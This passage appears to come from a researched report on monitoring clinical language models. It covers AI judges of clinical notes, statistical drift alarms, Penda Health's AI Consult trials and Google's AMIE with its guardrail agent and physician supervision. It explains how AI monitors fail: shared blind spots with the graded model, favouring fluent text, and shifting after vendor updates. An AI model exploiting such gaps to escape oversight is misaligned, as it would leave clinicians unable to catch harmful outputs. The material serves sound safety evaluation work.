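Reviewers read 65 notes instead of 1,000 and find 16 of the 20 errors. The other 49 flags are false, so reviewers may tire of them and start dismissing real errors too. The four missed errors are among the 935 unflagged notes, which nobody would otherwise read. If reviewers check 100 of those at random, they have about a 64% chance of finding none of the four. The hospital therefore needs a larger sample or planted errors to find out what the judge misses.

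The example also shows why high agreement can mislead. The judge is right about 947 of the 1,000 notes, or 94.7%, but a useless judge that cleared every note would be right about 98% of them. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.36 for the first judge and 0 for the second. A hospital choosing a judge should ask for its two error rates on notes like the hospital's own before asking about agreement.

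Two reviews collect such figures from published studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 134 studies, though only some reported a comparison with experts that the review could summarise. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies and grouped the results by task, combining several measures of agreement.

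| Review | What it measured | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues | Agreement with experts, 13 studies | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Kappa, 10 studies | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Correlation with experts' scores, 13 studies | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |
| Li, Akhtar and colleagues | Structured documentation | 0.82–0.93 | n/a |
| Li, Akhtar and colleagues | Partly structured tasks | 0.64–0.79 | n/a |
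| Li, Akhtar and colleagues | Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 | n/a |

Judges do best when the question is narrow and the text they are given contains the answer. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues describe, a judge checked 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89%. Agreement was 73% for replies in mental health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. These results support using judges to check visit notes and summaries, but give much less support for using them to grade medical advice.

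Agreement between a judge and clinicians can be low because the clinicians disagree with one another. In one benchmark that Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite, a panel of language models agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed among themselves (0.47 against 0.43). Agreement also depends on the reference used. Li, Li and colleagues report a judge whose agreement was 0.83 when it only had to match any one expert, and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

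Judges may give fluent writing high scores despite factual errors, or treat a confident tone as a sign of competence. They can also hallucinate flaws in a text that has none. In one test of medical concepts, a judge's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. In clinical summarisation, Li, Li and colleagues found that judges performed poorly at detecting hallucinations, the error that a hospital may most want them to find. This contrasts with the 89% above and suggests that performance depends heavily on how the hospital breaks up the task.

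A judge may also have the same gaps as the model it grades. If both learned from similar data, both may miss a dangerous drug interaction, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 36 of the 49 studies used judges from OpenAI's GPT family. They recommend a judge from a different developer than the model under review, and for riskier uses a panel from several developers. They calculate that three independent judges, each wrong 15% of the time, reach a wrong majority verdict about 6% of the time. If the judges' errors are strongly correlated, the figure rises to about 11%, which is not much better than a single judge. Three judges used in sequence do worse, because at least one of them is wrong in 39% of cases.

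The studies offer hospitals little evidence about using a judge month after month. None of the 49 tested whether the judge's verdicts stayed stable over time, and only one had put a judge into production. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest used a median of three. None examined whether judges take proper account of the individual patient. A judge might, for example, approve a recommendation that is sensible for most patients but dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

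Instability matters because a vendor can update the judge too. Suppose that, after an update, the judge in the example above clears 94% of sound notes instead of 95%. It now flags about 75 notes, although the notes are no worse. If instead the judge stays the same and serious errors double, it flags 80. A hospital that charts flags can hardly tell these events apart. It should chart the errors that reviewers confirm, which stay at 16 in the first case and rise to 32 in the second.

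Li, Akhtar and colleagues also propose running the judge regularly on fixed cases with known answers and raising an alert when the results move more than 5% from the baseline. They suggest a formal review when people override more than 15% of its verdicts. Both limits are starting points that nobody has yet validated in clinical use. The 15% limit would be far too strict for the example, where the judge is useful even though reviewers reject three-quarters of its flags.

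### Telling a real rise from chance

Reviewers will not confirm exactly 16 errors every month, even if nothing changes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose that hospitals treat each check as a formal hypothesis test. Let M₀ be the model's performance before launch, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate. The test chooses between two statements:

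no alarm: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

alarm: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital picks τ on clinical grounds. It also picks the false alarm rate, the chance that the test raises an alarm when performance has not dropped by more than τ. A common choice is 5%.

That figure applies to a single check. If a hospital tests new notes every month, and each test has a false alarm rate α, the chance of at least one false alarm in k months is

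1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at 5%, a year of monthly checks has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, and a year of weekly checks has a 93% chance. If the hospital adds each month's notes to all the earlier ones, the successive tests overlap, but the chance of a false alarm over 12 checks is still about one in five. A hospital that also charts ten departments separately should expect false alarms routinely.

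The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check. The table applies this to the earlier example, with 1,000 notes and an average of 16 confirmed serious errors a month.

| Alarm when reviewers confirm at least | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Alarm in the first month after errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 errors | 3.6% | 35% | 94% |
| 28 errors | 0.4% | 4.5% | 79% |

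The higher limit prevents most false alarms but is slower to catch a real problem. It raises an alarm by the second month after a doubling in about 96% of cases, so the delay is usually a month. That delay may be acceptable for visit notes that a doctor still reads. For a system that advises patients directly, a hospital would do better to accept more false alarms or check more notes each week.

Dolin and colleagues point to methods that don't require a fixed schedule. Some control the false alarm rate no matter how often someone checks the data. CUSUM control charts add up small deviations from one period to the next, so they can detect a gradual decline that never crosses a monthly limit.

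Labels, the expert verdicts on whether an output was right, are the largest expense in all these tests. Dolin and colleagues therefore want tests to be label-efficient, needing as few verdicts as possible. A hospital can use a cheaper stand-in for the verdict, such as a billing code or a later laboratory result, or have experts label the most informative cases. If reviewers read only the notes that look worst, the hospital cannot use the share of errors among them to estimate the share in the rest unless it corrects for how it chose the notes. Dolin and colleagues cite case-selection methods that keep the false alarm rate valid.

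Dolin and colleagues also suggest checking the inputs first, which requires no expert verdicts. The data may change because patients become older, while the right answer for each patient stays the same, or because a disease such as flu becomes more common for a season. A new guideline may also change the right answer itself. They call this concept drift, and detecting it does require expert verdicts. If a test finds a significant change, the hospital tests the model's performance and then looks for the patients most affected.

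This order of work suits predictive models, and Dolin and colleagues say that their framework does not yet cover language models. The tests on error counts still apply easily. Once experts have marked each note as containing a serious error or not, the hospital can test the counts like those of any other model. The input tests work less well. Kellogg and colleagues argue that a sepsis model inevitably gets worse as patients diverge from those it learned from, but that nobody can assume this of a language model, which was not trained for any particular clinical task or population. Its notes may therefore be unaffected by a change in patients but get worse after a small change in the instructions. Hospitals should still monitor the inputs, including their length and language, but treat a change as a reason to read more notes rather than as a sign of failure.

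### Pooling tasks that use the same skill

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks. Monitoring each task separately leaves reviewers less time for each one, and a fault that affects several tasks may be too rare in any one of them to be noticed. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring by capability, meaning a skill that several tasks share, such as summarising, translating, extracting data or answering questions. The hospital would combine the signals from all tasks that use the same model and the same skill.

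In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find missing information in each task, but not often enough to raise concern. Only the combined data show that the model leaves information out when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens the inputs, and the model does better on all three tasks.

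Pooling results across tasks can make a shared rise in errors easier to detect. Suppose reviewers check 300 texts a month from each of three tasks and normally find omissions in 2%, or about six per task. Each task's chart raises an alarm at 14 omissions, and a pooled chart of all 900 texts raises one at 31. Both limits are about three standard deviations above the average. If the omission rate doubles in all three tasks, each separate chart has roughly a one in three chance of raising an alarm that month, compared with 82% for the pooled chart. At least one of the separate charts would probably raise an alarm, but the team responsible for it would look for a fault in its own task.

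Pooling makes a problem harder to detect when only one task deteriorates. If omissions double in the discharge instructions alone, the pooled chart has only a 9% chance of an alarm, because the unchanged omission rates in the other two tasks mask the increase. A separate chart for discharge instructions still has a one in three chance. The hospital can keep both kinds of chart, since they use the same reviews, but more charts produce more false alarms, so it has to raise the alarm limits.

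The case for monitoring by capability also assumes that a skill used in several tasks fails the same way in each. A summary for a surgeon and a leaflet for a patient both condense text, yet an omission that is harmless in one may be dangerous in the other. Kellogg and colleagues concede that the same repair may not work for every task, and that some high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a human in the loop, need separate monitoring. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet settled which capabilities to measure or how often. Their paper proposes a design but does not test it, so it is unknown whether the same faults appear across tasks in hospital models often enough to make pooling worthwhile.

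Central monitoring also covers only the uses a hospital knows about. A doctor can write instructions for a general chatbot in an afternoon and use them for months without telling anyone. Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals reward staff for reporting such uses and help them build the tool into the record system. That seems more likely to work than a ban, which would mostly discourage people from reporting.

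### How much live evidence exists

El Arab and colleagues searched four databases for research on clinical AI after its development, up to the end of February 2026. From 1,214 records they kept 18 studies, only some of which monitored a system in live use. Most of the studies came from high-income countries, and radiology was the most common specialty. The language-model studies tested safety before deployment, so they provide no evidence on live monitoring. None of the 18 studies was a prospective trial comparing ways of monitoring.

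The live and nearly live studies show that monitoring can find things that tests before launch would miss. Rohren and colleagues traced false positives in a radiology system to particular scanner makers and to flaws in the images, and documented a probable case of automation bias. Cook and colleagues found that some failures came from the software that routes images to the algorithm. They changed the routing rules and replaced a model. In a silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, a children's kidney model performed markedly worse on new patients than it had in development. Schinkel and colleagues monitored a blood culture model in real time and found that it stayed stable as conditions changed, which is also useful to know before paying to retrain it.

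Several studies found problems that one overall figure can hide. Chi and colleagues found that a model could still rank patients correctly by risk while the probabilities it gave them became less accurate. Kore and colleagues found clinically meaningful changes in the data with no obvious fall in overall performance. The likely equivalent for a language model is an average quality score that stays steady while omissions increase for patients who speak through an interpreter.

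El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search hospitals' internal reports, preprints or vendors' documents, so they will have missed monitoring that nobody published in a journal. That probably explains part of the gap between their 18 studies and the 58% of American hospitals that said in 2024 that they monitored all or most of their predictive models. What hospitals count as monitoring may explain the rest.

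Other figures suggest that monitoring is neglected, though each has limits. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. This figure covers what manufacturers documented, and hospitals may monitor a tool that came without a plan. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that evidence of benefit is even scarcer. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article does not name the review, so the figure is hard to check. It also concludes that monitoring was "entirely absent", which overstates the finding, since a study may not mention a mechanism that exists.

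### What monitoring costs

The main objection to this monitoring is that hospitals don't have time for it. Expert review is slow, and hospitals buy language models largely to save clinicians' time. At ten minutes per note, reviewing 1,000 notes takes about 167 hours. Kellogg and colleagues themselves consider it infeasible for people to track every measure for every model.

The proposed monitoring has two tiers. Automated tools and AI judges screen everything, and people read what those tools flag. In the example, reading 65 flagged notes takes about 11 hours a month and checking 100 cleared notes takes about 17 more, or 28 hours in total. The 31 physicians who tested the scribe at the University of California, Davis, could do this in just under three minutes each per working day. That is worthwhile if the scribe saves them more time than that, but reviewing would use up much of the gain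 from a tool that saves only a few seconds per message. The estimate leaves out the software, the investigations and the work of validating the AI judge, which takes expert time up front.

The amount of reading also depends on the hospital's goal. To notice that errors have doubled, a hospital needs to read about the same number of notes whether it produces 4,000 a month or 400,000, so a large hospital can monitor a small random share of its notes. To catch each dangerous note before it harms someone, it has to screen every note, and the work grows with the volume. Hospitals can reserve this full screening for the uses where a mistake would do most harm. Baydili and colleagues similarly think that checks after the fact may be enough for administrative tasks.

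Monitoring is hardest for small hospitals, which need nearly as many reviews as large ones but have fewer people to do them. El Arab and colleagues cite a study of British hospitals in which staffing, contracts and difficulty linking data held back the introduction of AI. Kellogg and colleagues suggest a shared "monitoring commons" for hospitals that use the same models. Each hospital would log its use in a standard format and report the faults it finds, without sharing patient data or the models. If one discovered that long inputs cause omissions, the others could check for the problem the same week. Each would still have to test its own instructions and record systems, because these differ between hospitals. A hospital that cannot do this testing can limit the model to texts that a clinician has time to check in full.

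## Penda Health's trial of an AI adviser in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. It has compared live care with and without a language model, first in a study with OpenAI and then in a randomised trial led by outside researchers. Patients at the clinics mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. A tool called AI Consult uses the model to check the officers' work.

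### From a button to a traffic light

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mainly used it for difficult or unclear cases, so it could not catch mistakes in cases they wrongly thought were simple.

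In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used this version. They judged 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and in 67 of those cases the final record at least partly reflected that advice. In another 362 visits, clinicians kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice. The 67 cases look like automation bias, but the count may overstate it. In most of the responses rated as major safety concerns, the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing could appear to have followed harmful advice.

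*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 consultations, was able to assess 99 and rated none of those harmful. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a sample of 99 would include no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards, although the tool or its use may also have changed between the reviews.

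The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician completes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions summarise relevant clinical guidelines and give examples of each alert level. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

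NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

Penda repeatedly changed the design to make such alerts usable. Early tests produced so many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold, though missing vital signs still trigger one. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda also tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

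### Errors per 1,000 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the trial began, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The two groups handled 39,579 visits, although the paper's abstract gives 39,849.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read records without patients' names and did not know the study was about an AI tool. They scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

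Korom and colleagues report relative reductions and the number needed to treat (NNT), which here is the number of visits with AI Consult needed to avert one error. It converts directly into an absolute number:

errors averted per 1,000 visits = 1,000 ÷ NNT

For diagnosis, the NNT was 18.1, so the tool averted about 55 errors per 1,000 visits. This was a 16% relative reduction, so clinicians without the tool must have made about 345 errors per 1,000 visits (55.2 ÷ 0.16). The same calculation gives the other rows.

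| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Errors per 1,000 visits without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 278 | 190 | 88 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 349 | 313 | 36 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 345 | 290 | 55 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 568 | 496 | 72 |

The raters found a treatment error in about half of visits even when clinicians had the tool, partly because the raters were strict. They also often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors. Random disagreement between raters who don't know which group a visit belongs to is unlikely to create a difference between the groups, but it makes the absolute error rates uncertain.

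Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. Clinicians in the AI group had revised their records in response to another OpenAI model, and a model from the same company may have rated those revisions too favourably, so the physicians' lower figure is safer to use.

Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they felt that the clinic had taken them seriously.

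Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them in the AI group. The reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm. In three of the AI group's cases the tool failed to suggest a safer course, and in three others it raised alerts that clinicians did not see or did not follow. One of those patients was an infant with low oxygen who died after the tool issued red alerts to give oxygen. This happened in the first weeks, when the software did not display red alerts reliably. Staff reports are a limited check on safety because they include only problems that someone noticed and connected with the visit.

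Clinicians in the AI group also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the comparison group. If that difference was typical, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error averted, though they also avoided other errors in that time.

### Visits left in red

Penda's main monitoring measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the record was still red. The software also generated alerts for the comparison group without showing them, so Penda could measure the same rate without warnings. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference.

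Penda's clinical leaders reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so they looked into why clinicians did not act on them. Staff who sat in on visits discovered that the volume of requests had slowed the software, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, too late for an alert to help.

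In March, Penda began coaching. Experienced users at each clinic encouraged colleagues to write notes during the visit and gave weekly feedback. Each clinician with the tool received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which any part of the record was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, with no similar fall in the comparison group. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end.

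| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that coaching works. Coaching may well have helped, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. If coaching had no effect, a difference at least as large would occur by chance about 7% of the time for treatment and 18% for diagnosis. Clinicians also had faster software and more practice by then. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have to coach a randomly chosen half of the clinicians who use the tool.

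For diagnosis and treatment, the colours corresponded to the physicians' ratings. Raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose diagnosis was left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. A green tick therefore provides only modest reassurance, since raters still found errors in a third of the treatments left in green. For tests, the colour was not clearly related to errors.

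A clinic that relies on the left-in-red rate should check it against reviewed visits. A clinician can sometimes clear an alert by adding a sentence to the record without changing the patient's care, and notes in the AI group became longer.

### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, a second began in all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost contact with only about 1%. Kenyan family physicians then judged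 each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The estimated absolute difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

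The raw rate of treatment failures was slightly higher in the AI group, but the adjustment reversed that result. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If the clinics that contributed more patients to the AI group also had more treatment failures, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the reversal is a reason for caution. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning the higher raw rate.

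The trial was too small for the effect that the first study would lead one to expect. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 20 to 10 per 1,000. But treatment errors had fallen by only 12.7% in the first study. If failures fell in the same proportion, the tool would prevent about 2.5 per 1,000. The usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

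With failure rates of p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.0175, this gives about 46,000 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the planners increased their sample by half. The same increase here brings the total for both groups to about 139,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need that number of patients to detect a meaningful difference.

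The physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. More specific measures did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group were treated correctly with regard to antibiotics, which included receiving none if none were needed. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

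In both studies, physicians reading the records preferred the care given with AI Consult, but neither study found a clear benefit for patients. The trial does not contradict the first study, because a modest benefit lies well within the trial's range of plausible effects. The contrast between the trial's groups may also have been weaker than in the first study. Penda's clinicians could use the button version in 2024, so some in the control group may already have learned from it. The researchers also added no incentives to follow the alerts.

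University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospitalisations and six deaths to the tool. However, by the rule of three, finding no such harm among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues themselves warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

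### Judging the record and judging the patient

In the first study, physicians found fewer errors in the records of clinicians with the tool. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes this as clinicians making fewer errors. But a rater cannot see a symptom that the clinician failed to ask about, and a fuller note may look like better care even if the patient received the same treatment.

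*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, tested how much this matters. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. For 59 patients, university-affiliated physicians who had not met them also rated the plans from the records.

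For those 59 patients, the outside reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Across all 450 patients whose plans these physicians rated, the error rate fell from 64% by about 1 point. Laboratory tests did not show a clear benefit either. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they detected no more cases of any of the three conditions.

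The outside reviewers may still have been right about some patients. They had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, which causes most of its harm years later. Abaluck and colleagues had also chosen the 59 patients because the first ratings showed serious problems or large changes. The Nigerian results do not overturn those from Nairobi, where the staff, the model's instructions and the way it gave advice were different, but they are a good reason not to treat 55 fewer diagnostic errors in the records as 55 better diagnoses. Penda could check by having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients before rating the records.

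### Who ran the studies and who acts on the advice

OpenAI supplied the model for the first study, paid for the research, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded raters protect against some bias, but not against choices about what to measure or emphasise. The trial was more independent because the Gates Foundation funded it and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

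Both studies took place in one private, urban network that already audited its clinicians and had its own software team. Clinics with weaker care might have more errors to prevent, but fewer resources to adjust alerts and coach staff. The trial also tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model may give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it.

In the trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Health workers in Nigeria were barely better than chance at identifying which recommendations brought their plans closer to the physician's. Unlike some systems, AI Consult cannot question the patient, so it depends on the clinician for information.

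Penda could make red alerts binding, but clinicians would then have to follow even the 4% that the reviewers rated at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. It could instead escalate each unresolved red alert to a second clinician. After coaching, 20% of visits still had an unresolved red alert. At that rate, a network with 1,000 visits a day would have to review about 200 cases daily, many while the patient waits.

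## Google's AMIE and the decision to hand a case to a physician

At Penda's clinics, the model's output goes to a clinician rather than to the patient. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks to patients directly in a text chat, where it asks about their symptoms and works out possible diagnoses. Google's researchers therefore had to decide what AMIE may tell a patient and when a physician takes over. They have tried two arrangements, in which a physician either approves the advice after the chat or watches the chat live. In August 2026, Google still described AMIE as a research system.

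### Approval after the conversation

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but may not give individualised medical advice. They define such advice as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a test, a drug or a change of diet. A physician provides the advice later, so none has to be available during the chat.

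The system has three parts, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The first interviews the patient. It asks broad questions until it can list possible diagnoses, then narrower ones to tell them apart, and finally summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections. The second part, the guardrail agent, checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if necessary, up to three times. After the chat, the third part writes a structured note for the physician and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps.

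The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. A physician therefore reviews the advice before the patient receives it, but does not supervise the conversation as it happens.

In a test on earlier AMIE consultations, the guardrail agent's model classified 96% of turns correctly. Those consultations had about 13 turns each, so it would misjudge at least one turn in about 40% of them. Some of those mistakes would be false alarms, and the first part of the system also has instructions not to give advice. People find the distinction difficult too, and three medical students who labelled the same turns agreed on 80% of them.

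### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario with g-AMIE, with a physician early in independent practice, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the drafts without knowing whether an AI or a clinician had taken the history, and 19 other physicians rated the results.

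| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations rated free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that "definitely" contained it | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct, according to an AI judge | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
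| Overall result after review rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

A single rater judged whether each consultation broke the ban. The rater found no definite breach in 60 consultations, but by the rule of three this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The comparison also favours g-AMIE, because the clinicians had no training in text consultations or in withholding advice, and physicians normally learn to take a history and work towards a diagnosis at the same time. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of clinicians' ability in practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

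Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could review five patients in the time of three consultations, a useful but modest saving. Reviews of g-AMIE took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' work, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

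It is less clear that the reviews improved the advice. The reviewers consistently corrected hallucinations, but their edits improved the rated quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The independent raters also thought reviewers had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43% of cases. Physicians' disagreement about what a good note contains may partly explain these results. Inattention, which weakens the review of AI-drafted messages, was not the cause, because the reviewers changed a great deal.

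The raters also checked whether each plan recommended more urgent or intensive care when the scenario required it. g-AMIE and both groups of clinicians seldom recommended it needlessly, but several times failed to recommend it when it was necessary. Reviewers often added such a recommendation. They could send a message or request another consultation, but wanted other options too, such as phoning the patient, ordering tests or calling an ambulance.

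### A physician watching live

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their clinician.

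A physician supervised all of every chat over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The patient knew about the supervisor but could not see them. Supervisors had instructions to interrupt if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if they thought it could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes.

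No supervisor stopped a chat. In three cases, the supervisor made a remark to the patient during the chat or at the end. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The Lancet later published the study (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Two of the three remarks in the original paper concerned possible emergencies, so AMIE may have needed a physician's help even though no supervisor stopped a chat.

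Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Each model therefore handled only about 50 chats, so the upper bound for each is about 6%. Patients may also have behaved differently because they knew a physician was watching.

The study could not test how AMIE handles a real emergency, because clinic staff had already sent such patients elsewhere. It also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two of the 114 patients who started had an excluded concern that screening missed, because their records listed a different reason for the visit.

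In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned after appointments, they said they had not had a chance to read either AMIE's transcript or its summary. A service that escalates a case therefore has to confirm that someone has opened the case.

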